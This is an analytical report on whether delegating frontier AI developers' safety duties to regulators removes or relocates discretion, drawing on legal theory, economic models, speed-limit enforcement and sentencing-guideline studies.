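# Whether delegating AI developers' safety duties to regulators removes or relocates discretion

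## The duty, the standard and the discretion in question

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. It belongs to negligence law, a branch of the civil law of tort, under which injured people sue for compensation. The duty binds AI companies as it binds shipping lines and hospitals. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models; most US laws on the subject identify them by training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their safety duties are to test a model for dangerous capabilities, to report the results and any serious incidents, and to mitigate risks by adding safeguards or withholding the model.

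The first laws on frontier models, in the European Union and several US states, rely on safety frameworks, documents in which developers themselves set out how they assess and handle severe risks. In late 2026, legislators in several countries want to go further and have a regulator fix the content of the duty through binding standards. That would take some judgements away from developers, but it may not reduce the number of judgements to be made, because the agency, an auditor, a court, or the same developer at a later step may still have to make them.

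### How a court decides what was reasonable

A company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The duty does not depend on a contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it. In one of the paper's examples, researchers at a developer prompt a model to write a computer worm to find out whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The developer may have to pay for the damage if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

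A court decides what was reasonable only after the harm has occurred. Judges and juries consider precedent, expert opinion, industry practice, and any statute meant to prevent that sort of harm. Breaching such a statute is strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence. Unless the legislature has specified otherwise, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care. So a developer could meet every requirement a regulator sets and still face a jury that thinks it should have done more.

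The classic case on industry custom concerns two tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast predicted worse weather. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast because their radio sets, which belonged to them and not to the tugs' owner, did not work.

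In *The Tj Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with radios, even though only one line on the coast had done so. He wrote that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, but that a whole trade may lag behind in taking up a new device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but following it is not a defence. A developer that falls below its competitors' practice gives the plaintiff a strong argument, while one that matches them could still be held liable.

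*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the case to frontier AI, describes going without a radio as common practice. But Hand found no custom either way, since some tugs had sets and others did not, so his remark about precautions that a whole industry neglects went further than the case needed. He also considered a statute on ship radio, which required a transmitter for calling for help but no receiver. Despite this fixed requirement, the court still had to decide whether the tugs should have had receivers.

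In 1947 Hand put the weighing of precautions into an inequality. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For a radio on a tug, a judge could guess all three. For a safeguard on a new AI model, the developer may be the only party with the data to estimate P, and L may exceed anything it could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues count the size of the possible loss among the reasons why tort law cannot do the job alone. Plaintiffs will also struggle to trace an injury to a particular model, most viable claims settle before judgment, and a final ruling can take years or even decades. If forced to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably take regulation.

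### What "standard" means

Lawyers and engineers use the word *standard* for different things, and AI policy uses both senses. In legal theory, a rule is a requirement whose content somebody fixes before anyone acts, such as a duty to report an incident within 72 hours. A standard is a requirement whose content is settled only when somebody applies it, such as a duty to take reasonable care or maintain adequate safeguards. *Open-ended standard* is a clearer name for the legal kind, because engineers use "standard" to mean a published technical document, often a voluntary one such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Kierans and colleagues argue that such voluntary documents can already carry legal weight in the United States, since courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and may consult these documents to decide what is reasonable.

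Under the current proposals, a regulator would issue *safety standards*, which are binding requirements that can be either specific rules or open-ended standards. "Notify the agency within 72 hours" would be a rule, while "Keep safeguards adequate to the risk" would leave almost as much open as the duty of care it replaced. We therefore can't tell how much judgement will remain just from knowing that a regulator sets the standard.

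Schneider (1992) observed in *Discretion and Rules* that the law has to govern millions of people through broadly applicable rules, which are bound to be incomplete, ambiguous, and unfair in some cases. Giving discretion to the administrators and judges who apply the rules reduces these problems, but it also weakens the advantages of having rules and invites abuse.

### Weak and strong discretion, on paper and in practice

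Discretion is an actor's authority, in law or in practice, to choose between outcomes that the governing text does not decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated a weak sense of the word from a strong one, with a sergeant as his example. Suppose a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgement, since experience is hard to compare, but the criterion comes from the lieutenant. That is weak discretion. If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant sets the criterion himself and has discretion in the strong sense. Others may still call his choice stupid. They cannot call it disobedient. (Dworkin counted a final say that nobody may overturn, such as a referee's, as weak discretion as well.)

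A frontier developer has at most weak discretion over testing if it must use a method the agency has prescribed to test whether its models can help build biological weapons. If it must instead test for "severe risks" as its own safety framework defines them, it has strong discretion over what counts as severe.

An actor can also have more latitude in practice than the law gives it. This happens when a text appears to decide a matter but nobody can or will hold the actor to it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect large gaps in information and technical competence between regulators and frontier developers. Such gaps could leave a developer with a good deal of latitude under a text that gives it none.

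### Seven decision points, tried on a speed limit

Any safety duty involves seven choices, or decision points, and the tests for removal and relocation apply to each one separately. A reform removes discretion at a decision point if nobody can still choose between outcomes there under the new text. It relocates the discretion if another actor can now make the choice, or if the same actor can make it at another step. If the same actor makes the same choice at the same step as before, the reform has changed nothing at that point.

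Suppose a country replaces "drive carefully" with a limit of 50 km/h.

| Decision point | In a frontier developer's duty | Who chooses under "drive carefully" | Who chooses under a 50 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Which companies and models? | Nobody: the text covers every driver | Nobody: the text covers every driver on that road |
| Which risks count | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control? | Driver, then officer and jury | Traffic authority, when it sets the limit |
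| Threshold | How dangerous is too dangerous? | Driver, then officer and jury | Traffic authority, then police |
| Test method | Which tests, and how hard do testers push? | Officer, by observation | Whoever approves the device, then the officer who writes the ticket |
| Whether mitigation is adequate | Are the safeguards enough? | Driver, then officer and jury | Nobody: any speed up to 50 is within the limit |
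| Exceptions | When may the duty give way? | Driver and jury, as part of "carefully" | Emergency driver, then the force that reviews the case |
| Enforcement | Whom to investigate, and what penalty? | Police and courts | Police and courts |

Montana had a real "drive carefully" law. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 mph on a dry, almost empty highway. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general couldn't give the Montana Supreme Court a number either. He answered that it would depend on the conditions and on the officer, and about 190 officers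 were on the road with no specific guidelines. Trieweiler (1998), in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, wrote for the court that the statute left police, judges and juries to decide case by case how fast was too fast. The court struck down that part of the statute as void for vagueness.

Trieweiler noted that working out a safe speed requires calculating sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they post a sign. In the terms used here, he was recommending a good form of relocation, in which one qualified body chooses once, in public, for every driver. Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported that the top speed on Montana's interstates afterwards became 75 mph, day and night. But the court was applying a test for criminal statutes, and it left Montana's laws against careless and reckless driving in place, so the ruling is not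 a case against open-ended duties in general.

Someone has to choose the speed limit, and in England local traffic authorities do so wherever they want one below the national limit, under the Department for Transport's *Setting local speed limits* (2013). Authorities used to start from the 85th percentile, the speed that 85 drivers in 100 do not exceed. The department's newer guidance has them start from the mean speed, which, as *To the Limit* points out, will almost certainly be lower. The change in statistical method therefore lowers limits before anyone has looked at a particular street.

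The police then choose a second limit, the speed at which they start to penalise drivers. Hatton (2025), in *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences*, sets out these thresholds for UK forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. In a 30 mph zone (about 50 km/h), an approved device may overstate a car's speed by at most 2 mph, so police could act from 32, but the recommended penalties start at 35. Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers know that they are unlikely to face any action below it, even though driving at 33 is still illegal. Police can change this second limit without changing the legal one. According to Auto Express' *UK speed camera tolerances*, London's force cut its tolerance from 10 per cent plus 3 mph to 10 per cent plus 2, and speeding fines in the city went up.

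New Zealand Police removed the written tolerance for speeding in May 2021, when it dropped its threshold guidance to make plain that the posted limit is the maximum. It said the change did not alter officers' ability to exercise discretion in individual circumstances, so the choice of whether to enforce the limit stayed with the officer on the road.

In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at 10 mph over the limit, and officers commonly write down a speed just below the jump, as UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing* describes. Of nearly a million highway patrol tickets from 2005 to 2015, more than 30 per cent were for exactly 9 mph over, according to Quartz's *Racial bias is often about who the police go easy on*, which reported on an early version of the research. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get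 this discount and estimated that 42 per cent of officers practised discrimination. The fine schedule was exact to the mile per hour, but officers still had discretion over the speed they wrote on the ticket.

A fixed speed limit also needs an exception that a rule to "drive carefully" would not need. UK law exempts fire, ambulance and police vehicles when keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder the purpose of the journey. The driver decides in each case whether the exemption applies, and Hatton asks police forces to check a sample of the exemption claims afterwards.

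The fixed limit did remove one choice. Under the old wording, an officer or a jury could find 48 km/h too fast for the conditions, and now neither can. But this applies only to the speeding offence. There is usually also a law against careless driving, which remains as open-ended as before.

Frontier AI is harder to fit to this pattern because it has no exact equivalent of speed, a single quantity that a device can measure to within 2 mph. Computing power comes closest, and legislators have used it to decide who is covered, though they did not agree on the figure. The EU's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues note, has a presumption that starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual US number. A regulator can fix a reporting deadline to the hour, but somebody still has to judge whether an event was an incident. Testing has no such quantity either, since what a model can do depends partly on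 how hard the testers try to draw it out. Somebody must also decide when the safeguards are enough to meet the duty to mitigate, whereas the speed limit removed that choice.

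## What legal and economic theory predicts

The 50 km/h limit settled one question about driving and left several others for new people to decide. Theorists disagree about which of these results to expect in general. Legal philosophers have argued over whether a rule's wording can settle a case in advance at all, while economists and political scientists have asked when it is worthwhile to write such rules and who should write them.

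### Why judgement survives a rule

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why applying rules still takes some judgement. General words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where their meaning is unclear, a feature he called open texture. In his example, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out a child's electric toy car. Whoever applies the rule has to decide how much quiet in the park is worth compared with the child's fun.

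Hart argued that better drafting can't eliminate unclear cases. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. If they ban vehicles from a park without foreseeing toy cars, they haven't decided whether to ban those too. A further rule on how to interpret the ban would also use general words, so it would have unclear cases too.

The word "incident" in a reporting duty works the same way. The theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, is an incident on any reading. It is harder to say whether an AI agent opening a file outside its test environment and then stopping counts as one.

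Hart also described the technique that legislators now propose for AI. He wrote that where cases vary too much for one set of rules, a legislature can set a very general requirement, such as safe systems of work, and leave an administrative body to make rules for each industry. He treated the duty of care in negligence as a different answer to the same problem. Delegation therefore lets the legislature regulate without knowing how cases will vary, but the agency's rules will also have open texture.

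This is consistent with rules reducing discretion. Hart spent much of the same chapter attacking sceptics who thought that rules were a fiction and that the law was whatever judges did. He argued that rules usually guide people without anyone making a fresh judgement. His argument predicts that some discretion will remain in borderline cases, but it gives no reason to think that as much will remain as there was before the rules.

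In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis tied discretion to the limits that actually constrain an official's power, so an official whom nobody reviews has discretion whatever the statute says. He thought that American officials had far more discretion than they needed, much of it in decisions to do nothing, such as declining to investigate.

Davis proposed confining, structuring, and checking discretion. Confining it means setting limits on it, chiefly by getting agencies to write rules sooner. Structuring it means controlling how officials choose within those limits, for instance by making them publish their policies and the reasons for their decisions. Checking it means having someone else review the choice. For an AI agency, a 30-day limit on how long it may hold up a model would confine its discretion, a duty to publish reasons for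 each delay would structure it, and an appeal to a tribunal would check it.

Only confinement takes options away from an official. Structuring leaves the decision with the same official, and checking adds another decision-maker. Even confinement relocates some discretion, because the inspector's superiors write the rules that bind the inspector. Davis accepted this. He wanted to cut unnecessary discretion, and he thought it safer for an agency to settle a policy openly than for its staff to settle it case by case. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, took a similar view. In 1970 it urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to put its interpretations into rules "to the maximum feasible extent", and it later gave comparable advice to immigration, parole and banking officials.

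The hydraulic claim, which is more pessimistic, holds that discretion removed at one stage of a process reappears at another, as a fluid does under pressure. The argument developed around criminal sentencing. Albert Alschuler, in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power* (1978), warned that fixing sentences in advance would give prosecutors more power. If each offence carries a set sentence, the prosecutor largely determines the punishment by choosing the charge.

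This is a claim about behaviour, whereas Hart's was about language. It applies only when an actor wants an outcome other than the one the rule gives and still controls a related choice that can produce it. The Florida officers who wrote down 9 mph over the limit met both conditions. So might a developer who must withhold any model that fails a prescribed test but who decides how hard its staff push the model during the test. Before-and-after studies of courts and banks can show how often this happens. In theory, discretion may or may not reappear in this way, and the amount that reappears need not equal the amount removed.

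### Rules that bind even when they fit badly

The best case that discretion can be removed, rather than just relocated, comes from *Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. He analysed rules as entrenched generalisations, such as a restaurant's "no dogs" sign. The owner wants to spare customers from annoyance, and bans dogs because they often annoy people. The ban fits that purpose imperfectly, since it excludes a silent, well-trained dog and does nothing about other nuisances.

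Suppose a customer arrives with the silent dog. If the waiter may let it in because it will annoy nobody, the sign was only a rule of thumb, and the waiter is still applying the owner's purpose directly. If the waiter must turn it away, the generalisation is entrenched, meaning that it counts as a reason in itself even where the purpose behind it doesn't support it. Schauer argues that this entrenchment makes it a rule. The waiter no longer has a choice, so some decisions will be wrong.

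Suppose an AI safety standard forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on a named test of how much a model helps with weapons. Even if the developer has good evidence that the test overstates its model's danger, and the agency agrees, the model stays barred. A more dangerous model that scores 59 can be released. The standard removes discretion, as this report defines removal, because nobody has a choice at the threshold. If legislators find either result intolerable, they will add an exception, and someone will have to decide when it applies.

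Schauer himself saw two limits to the argument. First, he described rules as ways of allocating power, because they take a decision from the person on the spot and give it to whoever wrote the rule, such as whoever chose the number 60. Second, he thought that most rules bind only presumptively. They give way when the reasons against following them are strong enough, so someone still has to judge when they are. The restaurant can probably manage without exceptions, but a regulator whose rule is about to allow the release of a visibly dangerous model will want to be able to make one.

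### What it costs to decide early or late

An economist would ask whether entrenching an answer is worth the effort. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) based his analysis on whether a law gets its content before or after people act, and he separated this from how detailed the law is. A rule can run to hundreds of pages, and a court can apply an open-ended standard crudely, so a complaint that rules ignore relevant circumstances may really be a complaint about simple laws.

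Writing a rule takes a lot of work because the information must be gathered at the start, but applying it afterwards takes little. An open-ended standard takes little work to write, but everyone who has to follow or enforce it must work out what it requires in the case at hand. The more often the law will be used, the stronger the argument for a rule.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while an open-ended standard costs 10 to write and 10 per application. For n applications, the rule costs 100 + n in total and the standard costs 10 + 10n. The totals are equal at ten applications, and the rule is cheaper beyond that.

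For frontier AI, this result depends on how many releases a rule would cover before it became outdated. If five developers each release one major model a year, a release standard is applied five times a year. Over four years that makes 20 applications, enough to justify a rule if it lasts that long. If the technology changes so fast that the agency has to start again every year, it spends the 100 four times.

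| Applications | How often the agency writes the rule | Cost of the rule | Cost of the open-ended standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in one year | Once | 105 | 60 |
| 10 in all | Once | 110 | 110 |
| 20 over four years | Once | 120 | 210 |
| 20 over four years | Every year | 420 | 210 |
| 120 over four years | Every year | 520 | 1,210 |

With four rewrites, the break-even point rises from 10 applications to about 43. Few developers and fast obsolescence thus favour an open-ended standard, but even a handful of companies may make many reports, updates and safeguard changes. In the bottom row, where five developers each face a question six times a year, a rule costs less even if the agency rewrites it annually. Amending an old rule may also cost much less than writing a new one. On these numbers, the case for rules is strongest for frequent, repetitive duties such as reporting, and weakest for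 the rare decision about whether a new model's safeguards are good enough.

The figures are invented, and they leave out the harm a wrong answer would do, which is a serious omission where an error could cause a catastrophe. The example also assumes that the information can be bought at either date. But a developer that knows its own costs and test results better than the agency does can shape what the agency learns, whether the agency is writing a rule or judging a case.

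The timing Kaplow describes affects how many choices are made. Under an open-ended standard, someone has to work out what the standard requires in each of the 20 cases, although precedents will make some of the later ones routine. Under a rule, the agency works out the requirements once, and the later work is mostly checking compliance. The agency's single choice matters more than any of those it replaces because it governs all 20 cases, but people have fewer occasions to choose.

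### How precise a rule should be

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, asked how precise an agency's rules should be and judged them by three qualities. A transparent rule uses words that everyone in its audience understands the same way. An accessible rule is easy to apply to a concrete case. A congruent rule produces the results its author intended.

He applied these to the US ban on flying commercial airliners after turning 60. The regulator wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could ban flying after 60, ban pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is perfectly transparent but grounds many safe pilots. The ban on unreasonable risk seems to fit the regulator's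 aim, but different people will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are burdensome to use.

Adding exceptions doesn't solve this problem. If the agency exempts fit pilots from the age limit, it has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but measures the wrong thing, and a full medical definition would need the tables again. Similarly, listing factors under "unreasonable risk" adds little unless the agency also says how much weight each one gets.

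A duty on AI releases could take the same three forms: a ban on models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk, or tables that match test scores to safeguards. The computation limit would catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained efficiently. The tables might do better as long as the tests measured what they were supposed to.

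Diver came closest to describing relocation when he considered how people respond to a rigid rule. He predicted that pilots over 60 would ask for waivers from a rule that grounds them, and that handling their petitions would use up many of the resources the vague rule would have needed. The agency would then be judging individual fitness again, when it decides whom to exempt. It could prevent this by refusing all waivers, but it would then ground some pilots who are safe to fly. Diver also observed that making a rule more precise may replace errors in applying it with errors in writing it.

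His cost analysis also predicts where vague wording will be common. He considered a rule's effect on compliance, the cost of covering too much or too little conduct, and the costs of making and applying the rule. Agencies with crowded dockets tend to write bright-line rules. Legislatures and multi-member commissions tend to write vague ones, because members who disagree can settle on "unreasonable risk" more easily than on a number. Licensing criteria are usually vaguer than prohibitions, since they require a forecast about something large and complicated. Penalty rules are vaguer than the rules that establish a breach, and instructions to enforcement staff can contradict the public text.

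If the same pattern holds for AI, the criteria for approving a model before release would be among the vaguest parts of a safety law, even if the rest of the law were precise. This mechanism differs from the hydraulic one because the criteria would be vague whether or not discretion had been removed elsewhere, simply because precise criteria are hard to get right.

### Why legislators hand choices over

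Diver's rule-writer picks the wording that does society the most good, while political scientists assume that legislators have aims of their own. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compared Congress to a company deciding whether to make a component or buy it. Congress can write detailed policy itself, using scarce time and expertise, or it can delegate to an agency that knows more but may have different goals.

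A simple version of the mathematics shows the exchange. Suppose legislators want an outcome of 0 on some scale, and an event they can't foresee will push the result up or down by 4, with equal probability. Their loss is the square of the distance from 0. If they fix the policy themselves, the expected loss is 4² = 16. An expert agency sees the event before it acts and can correct for it, but it steers towards its own preferred outcome. If that lies at 2, the loss is 4 and legislators should delegate. If it lies at 5, the loss is 25 and they would do better to guess. In general they gain by delegating when

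b² < σ²,

where b is the distance between the agency's aim and theirs (the drift) and σ² is the variance of what they can't foresee.

With AI, the legislature could also delegate to the developer, and the agency may not know enough. Suppose the agency's aim is 1 away from the legislature's, but its ignorance leaves a variance of 9, for an expected loss of 1² + 9 = 10. A fully informed developer whose aim is 3 away produces a loss of 3² = 9 and is narrowly the better choice. If the developer's aim is 4 away, the loss is 4² = 16, as bad as the legislature's guess. The case for delegating to a regulator thus depends on how much the regulator knows as well as how closely its aim matches the legislature's. Hiring experts may strengthen that case more than adding statutory text.

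Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gives agencies less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), compared laws on the same subject across US states and across countries, using a law's length as a rough measure of how much it settles. Legislatures that disagreed with the executive wrote more detailed laws if they had the capacity, and otherwise left more open than they would have liked. A vague AI statute may therefore reflect either trust in the agency or a shortage of people able to draft a more detailed one.

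*The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019) found little evidence that US agencies wrote vaguer rules when courts deferred to their readings of those rules. Vague wording is similarly tempting to an agency because it leaves the agency free to decide later, but rule-writers often can't tell in advance which ambiguity will help them, and they expect courts to examine their reasoning. This is evidence against assuming that an AI agency would deliberately write vague rules to keep discretion, though it could still end up with plenty because it didn't know what to write.

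In all these models, legislators choose the total amount of discretion by setting narrower or wider bounds.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied this kind of reasoning to frontier AI. They proposed starting with high-level principles (open-ended standards, in the terms used here), such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build expertise. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

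In their view, some duties can be defined more exactly than others, and the same requirement can be vague in a statute, more exact in an agency's regulations and more exact again in a voluntary technical standard. They think reporting is ready for rules because a regulator can already list the categories of information it wants, while requirements for controlling dangerous training data should stay fairly abstract for now.

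US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific requirements towards principles, starting in the 1990s. The industry had found the requirements burdensome, and they had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But the technology came out of the military, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, began with more expertise than the industry.

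The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and some have aged better than others.

| Assumption in 2024 | How well it holds up in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change fast | Holds while new models keep bringing new capabilities |
| Many safety practices are immature | Holds for judging safeguards; weaker for published frameworks, which the first laws already rely on |
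| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Holds while outsiders lack comparable access to models |
| Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest | Holds, but could favour either approach |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Varies by country, with hiring and with powers to demand information |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | Plausible but unproven |
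| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for large companies; weaker if cheaper training brings small ones into scope |

Divergent incentives can undermine rules as well as principles, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. Schuett and colleagues make the same point.

The assumption about judging practices matters most. Schuett and colleagues argue that an official can assess a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, more easily than specify the right safeguards. That seems right for finding gaps in the argument or missing tests, but it is less obvious for judging the conclusion. To reject a competent safety case, an official needs an independent view of how much risk is acceptable and how far to trust the tests, which is much of what a rule-writer would need. Schuett and colleagues also wrote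 that regulators had the necessary expertise or would "soon have" some of it, which was partly a forecast about government hiring.

They suggest that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of the assumptions fails. That doesn't follow so easily for the assumption that the regulator can judge safety cases. A regulator that can't tell a good safety case from a bad one is unlikely to write good rules, so developers would probably go on deciding for themselves, even though the text formally puts the regulator in charge.

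In its early years the scheme would probably increase total discretion. Developers would still choose how to meet the principle, and regulators would gain considerable freedom to correct them. Under a plain duty of care, nobody outside the company judges its choices until a case reaches court. Any reduction would come later, when experience turns some of those judgements into rules.

### Supervisors with a free hand

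In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills embraces official discretion more openly. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with authority to decide what to do about it. He takes the model from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and require changes when something worries them, without waiting for a bank to break a fixed rule.

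For AI, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would begin by requiring regular reports and could then ask for more, observe internal meetings, and examine how the company used its own unreleased systems. At first they might do little more than share good practice among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a deployment, demand modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills expects the prospect of lighter treatment to encourage companies to be open.

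Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, since detailed rules for reporting or outside testing could achieve part of the objective. He may be right that they couldn't achieve all of it, because an official with a fixed checklist will miss hazards nobody anticipated, and a company that knows the checklist can prepare for it.

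Wills concedes that officials may become too deferential to companies that know more and pay much better. They may also act arbitrarily, or so vigorously that they block useful products. He acknowledges that companies may not know how to comply, that the supervisors' remit may expand, and that an agency holding developers' secrets would attract hackers. He thinks careful design and good hiring can keep these risks manageable.

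Regulatory capture bears most directly on whether delegation relocates discretion. If supervisors routinely accept a developer's account of its own safeguards, the company still makes the decision in practice, even though the law assigns it to the state. Arbitrariness is the opposite failure, in which the official does decide, but for reasons that are hard to predict or contest. Davis's remedies of published reasons and outside review would make both problems easier to spot, although a supervisor who works through informal advice may leave little to review, and some of the evidence will be too sensitive to publish.

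### What a constant total would require

The strict hydraulic claim is that the total amount of discretion stays the same whatever the law does. This assumes that discretion can be added up across seven decision points, but no theorist here supplies a common unit for comparing, say, freedom over a test method with freedom over a penalty. Diver came closest. He imagined giving a sample of people the same hypothetical cases and measuring how often they agree on what the rule requires. He considered such measures expensive proxies, and even good ones would measure only how much room a text leaves, not how much each choice matters.

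For rules only to relocate discretion, someone else would also have to need to make every choice that a rule closed. That isn't the case when people accept a rule that fits some cases badly. If the agency turns down every petition for an exemption from the age limit by a healthy pilot of 61, no one judges whether that particular pilot may fly. The judgement returns only if someone creates an exception, reinterprets the rule or declines to enforce it.

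For total discretion to stay the same, the choice made in writing the rule would have to equal all the choices it displaced. Kaplow's example gives no reason to expect this, because one decision about content can replace 20 others, and nobody has a unit for comparing the one with the 20. Review can also add a second decision-maker without taking any discretion from the first, so total discretion can grow as well as shrink.

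Finally, a rule relocates discretion only if someone is in a position to take up what it displaced. Prosecutors could take up discretion under fixed sentences because they controlled the charge. A developer can do the same under a fixed test threshold if it controls the testing and nobody repeats the tests. If an outside body runs the tests by a prescribed method and the threshold allows no exceptions, the developer can no longer gain discretion in this way, and how much the testers gain depends on how tightly the method binds them.

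## Before-and-after studies of sentencing guidelines and bank capital rules

Around 1980, American states began to adopt sentencing guidelines, tables that give judges a range of punishment, usually based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. Most guidelines set no limits on prosecutors, who could still offer concessions in return for a guilty plea. If the hydraulic claim is right, court records from before and after the guidelines should show discretion moving from judges to prosecutors.

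Bank capital rules provide a test of another way a regulated firm can regain discretion, which is by calculating the number that the rule depends on.

### How a charge can settle a sentence

*Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) describes the choice a federal prosecutor faces when police find a gun in the car that took a man to a burglary. The prosecutor must decide whether to allege that the burglary was a "crime of violence", that the gun was a "firearm", and that the man carried it in relation to the burglary. If all three hold, the statute requires the judge to add exactly five years to the sentence, but a lenient prosecutor can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. The prosecutor therefore has a choice about the five years that the judge does not. Juries rarely examine that choice, because about 97 per cent of federal convictions come from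 guilty pleas.

*Sentencing Reforms and Their Effects*, a National Academies review of the first wave of reforms, describes a Michigan county whose chief prosecutor forbade his staff to reduce charges in drug-sale cases from January 1973. Guilty pleas to reduced charges fell from 81 per cent of cases to 7.1 per cent. Defence lawyers soon began bargaining with judges over the sentence instead, so in this case discretion moved from the prosecutor to the judge.

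New York passed severe mandatory sentences for drug offences in the same year. The chance that someone arrested for a drug offence would be locked up stayed the same, because indictments and convictions became less frequent. A researcher with only the sentencing records would have thought the law worked, because the share of convicted people who went to prison or jail rose from 34 per cent in 1972 to 55 per cent in 1976.

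In Alaska, by contrast, bargaining over sentences fell from 43.5 to 13.1 per cent of cases in three cities after the attorney general banned every kind of plea bargaining in 1975. The National Academies distrusted the statistics in the study of the ban but thought its interviews with judges and lawyers supported the main finding. They explained the difference by arguing that a ban can work when the chief prosecutor wants it, monitors the staff and wins their support, but that lawyers tend to switch to another kind of bargain when only one kind is banned.

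### Minnesota before and after

Minnesota's guidelines of May 1980 were a harder test because they controlled judges tightly but did not control prosecutors. They fixed whether an offender went to prison and, within a narrow range, for how long. Judges did change their sentencing, according to the National Academies' figures. In 1978, 44 per cent of the offenders whom the later guidelines would have sent to prison went there. In 1980 and 1981, 77 per cent did.

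Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, examined whether the discretion these judges had lost had moved to prosecutors. He compared convicted felons in eight counties, which handled over 60 per cent of the state's felony cases, across three periods: 1,273 from two years before the guidelines, 1,369 from the first 18 months under them, and 1,738 from the following year. He reasoned that prosecutors using new power would strike more bargains, and perhaps file harsher initial charges so that they could concede more later.

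| | 1978 | May 1980 to October 1981 | October 1981 to September 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of the first charge (scale of 1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Bargain in which a charge was dismissed | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Bargain in which a charge was reduced | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Bargain over the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any bargain | 76% | 65% | 75% |

Apart from a late rise in dismissals, very little in these results fits the hydraulic claim. Miethe cared even more about whether prosecutors were favouring some defendants in bargains, which could have undone the guidelines' aim of making sentences neutral between social groups. He found little sign of this. Unemployed felons did become less likely to win a concession on the sentence. But in 1978, unemployed single men from racial minorities had been at a large disadvantage, beyond what each characteristic accounted for separately,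 and that disadvantage later disappeared. Miethe concluded that displacement is "not inevitable".

He suggested several reasons. Prosecutors deal with the same judges and defence lawyers every day, share their ideas of what a crime deserves, and have caseloads to clear. Offices in the large counties had at least informal policies on bargaining, and some prosecutors may have expected to be put under guidelines themselves if they misbehaved. Minnesota's prosecutors could thus have taken up discretion, but perhaps had little desire to.

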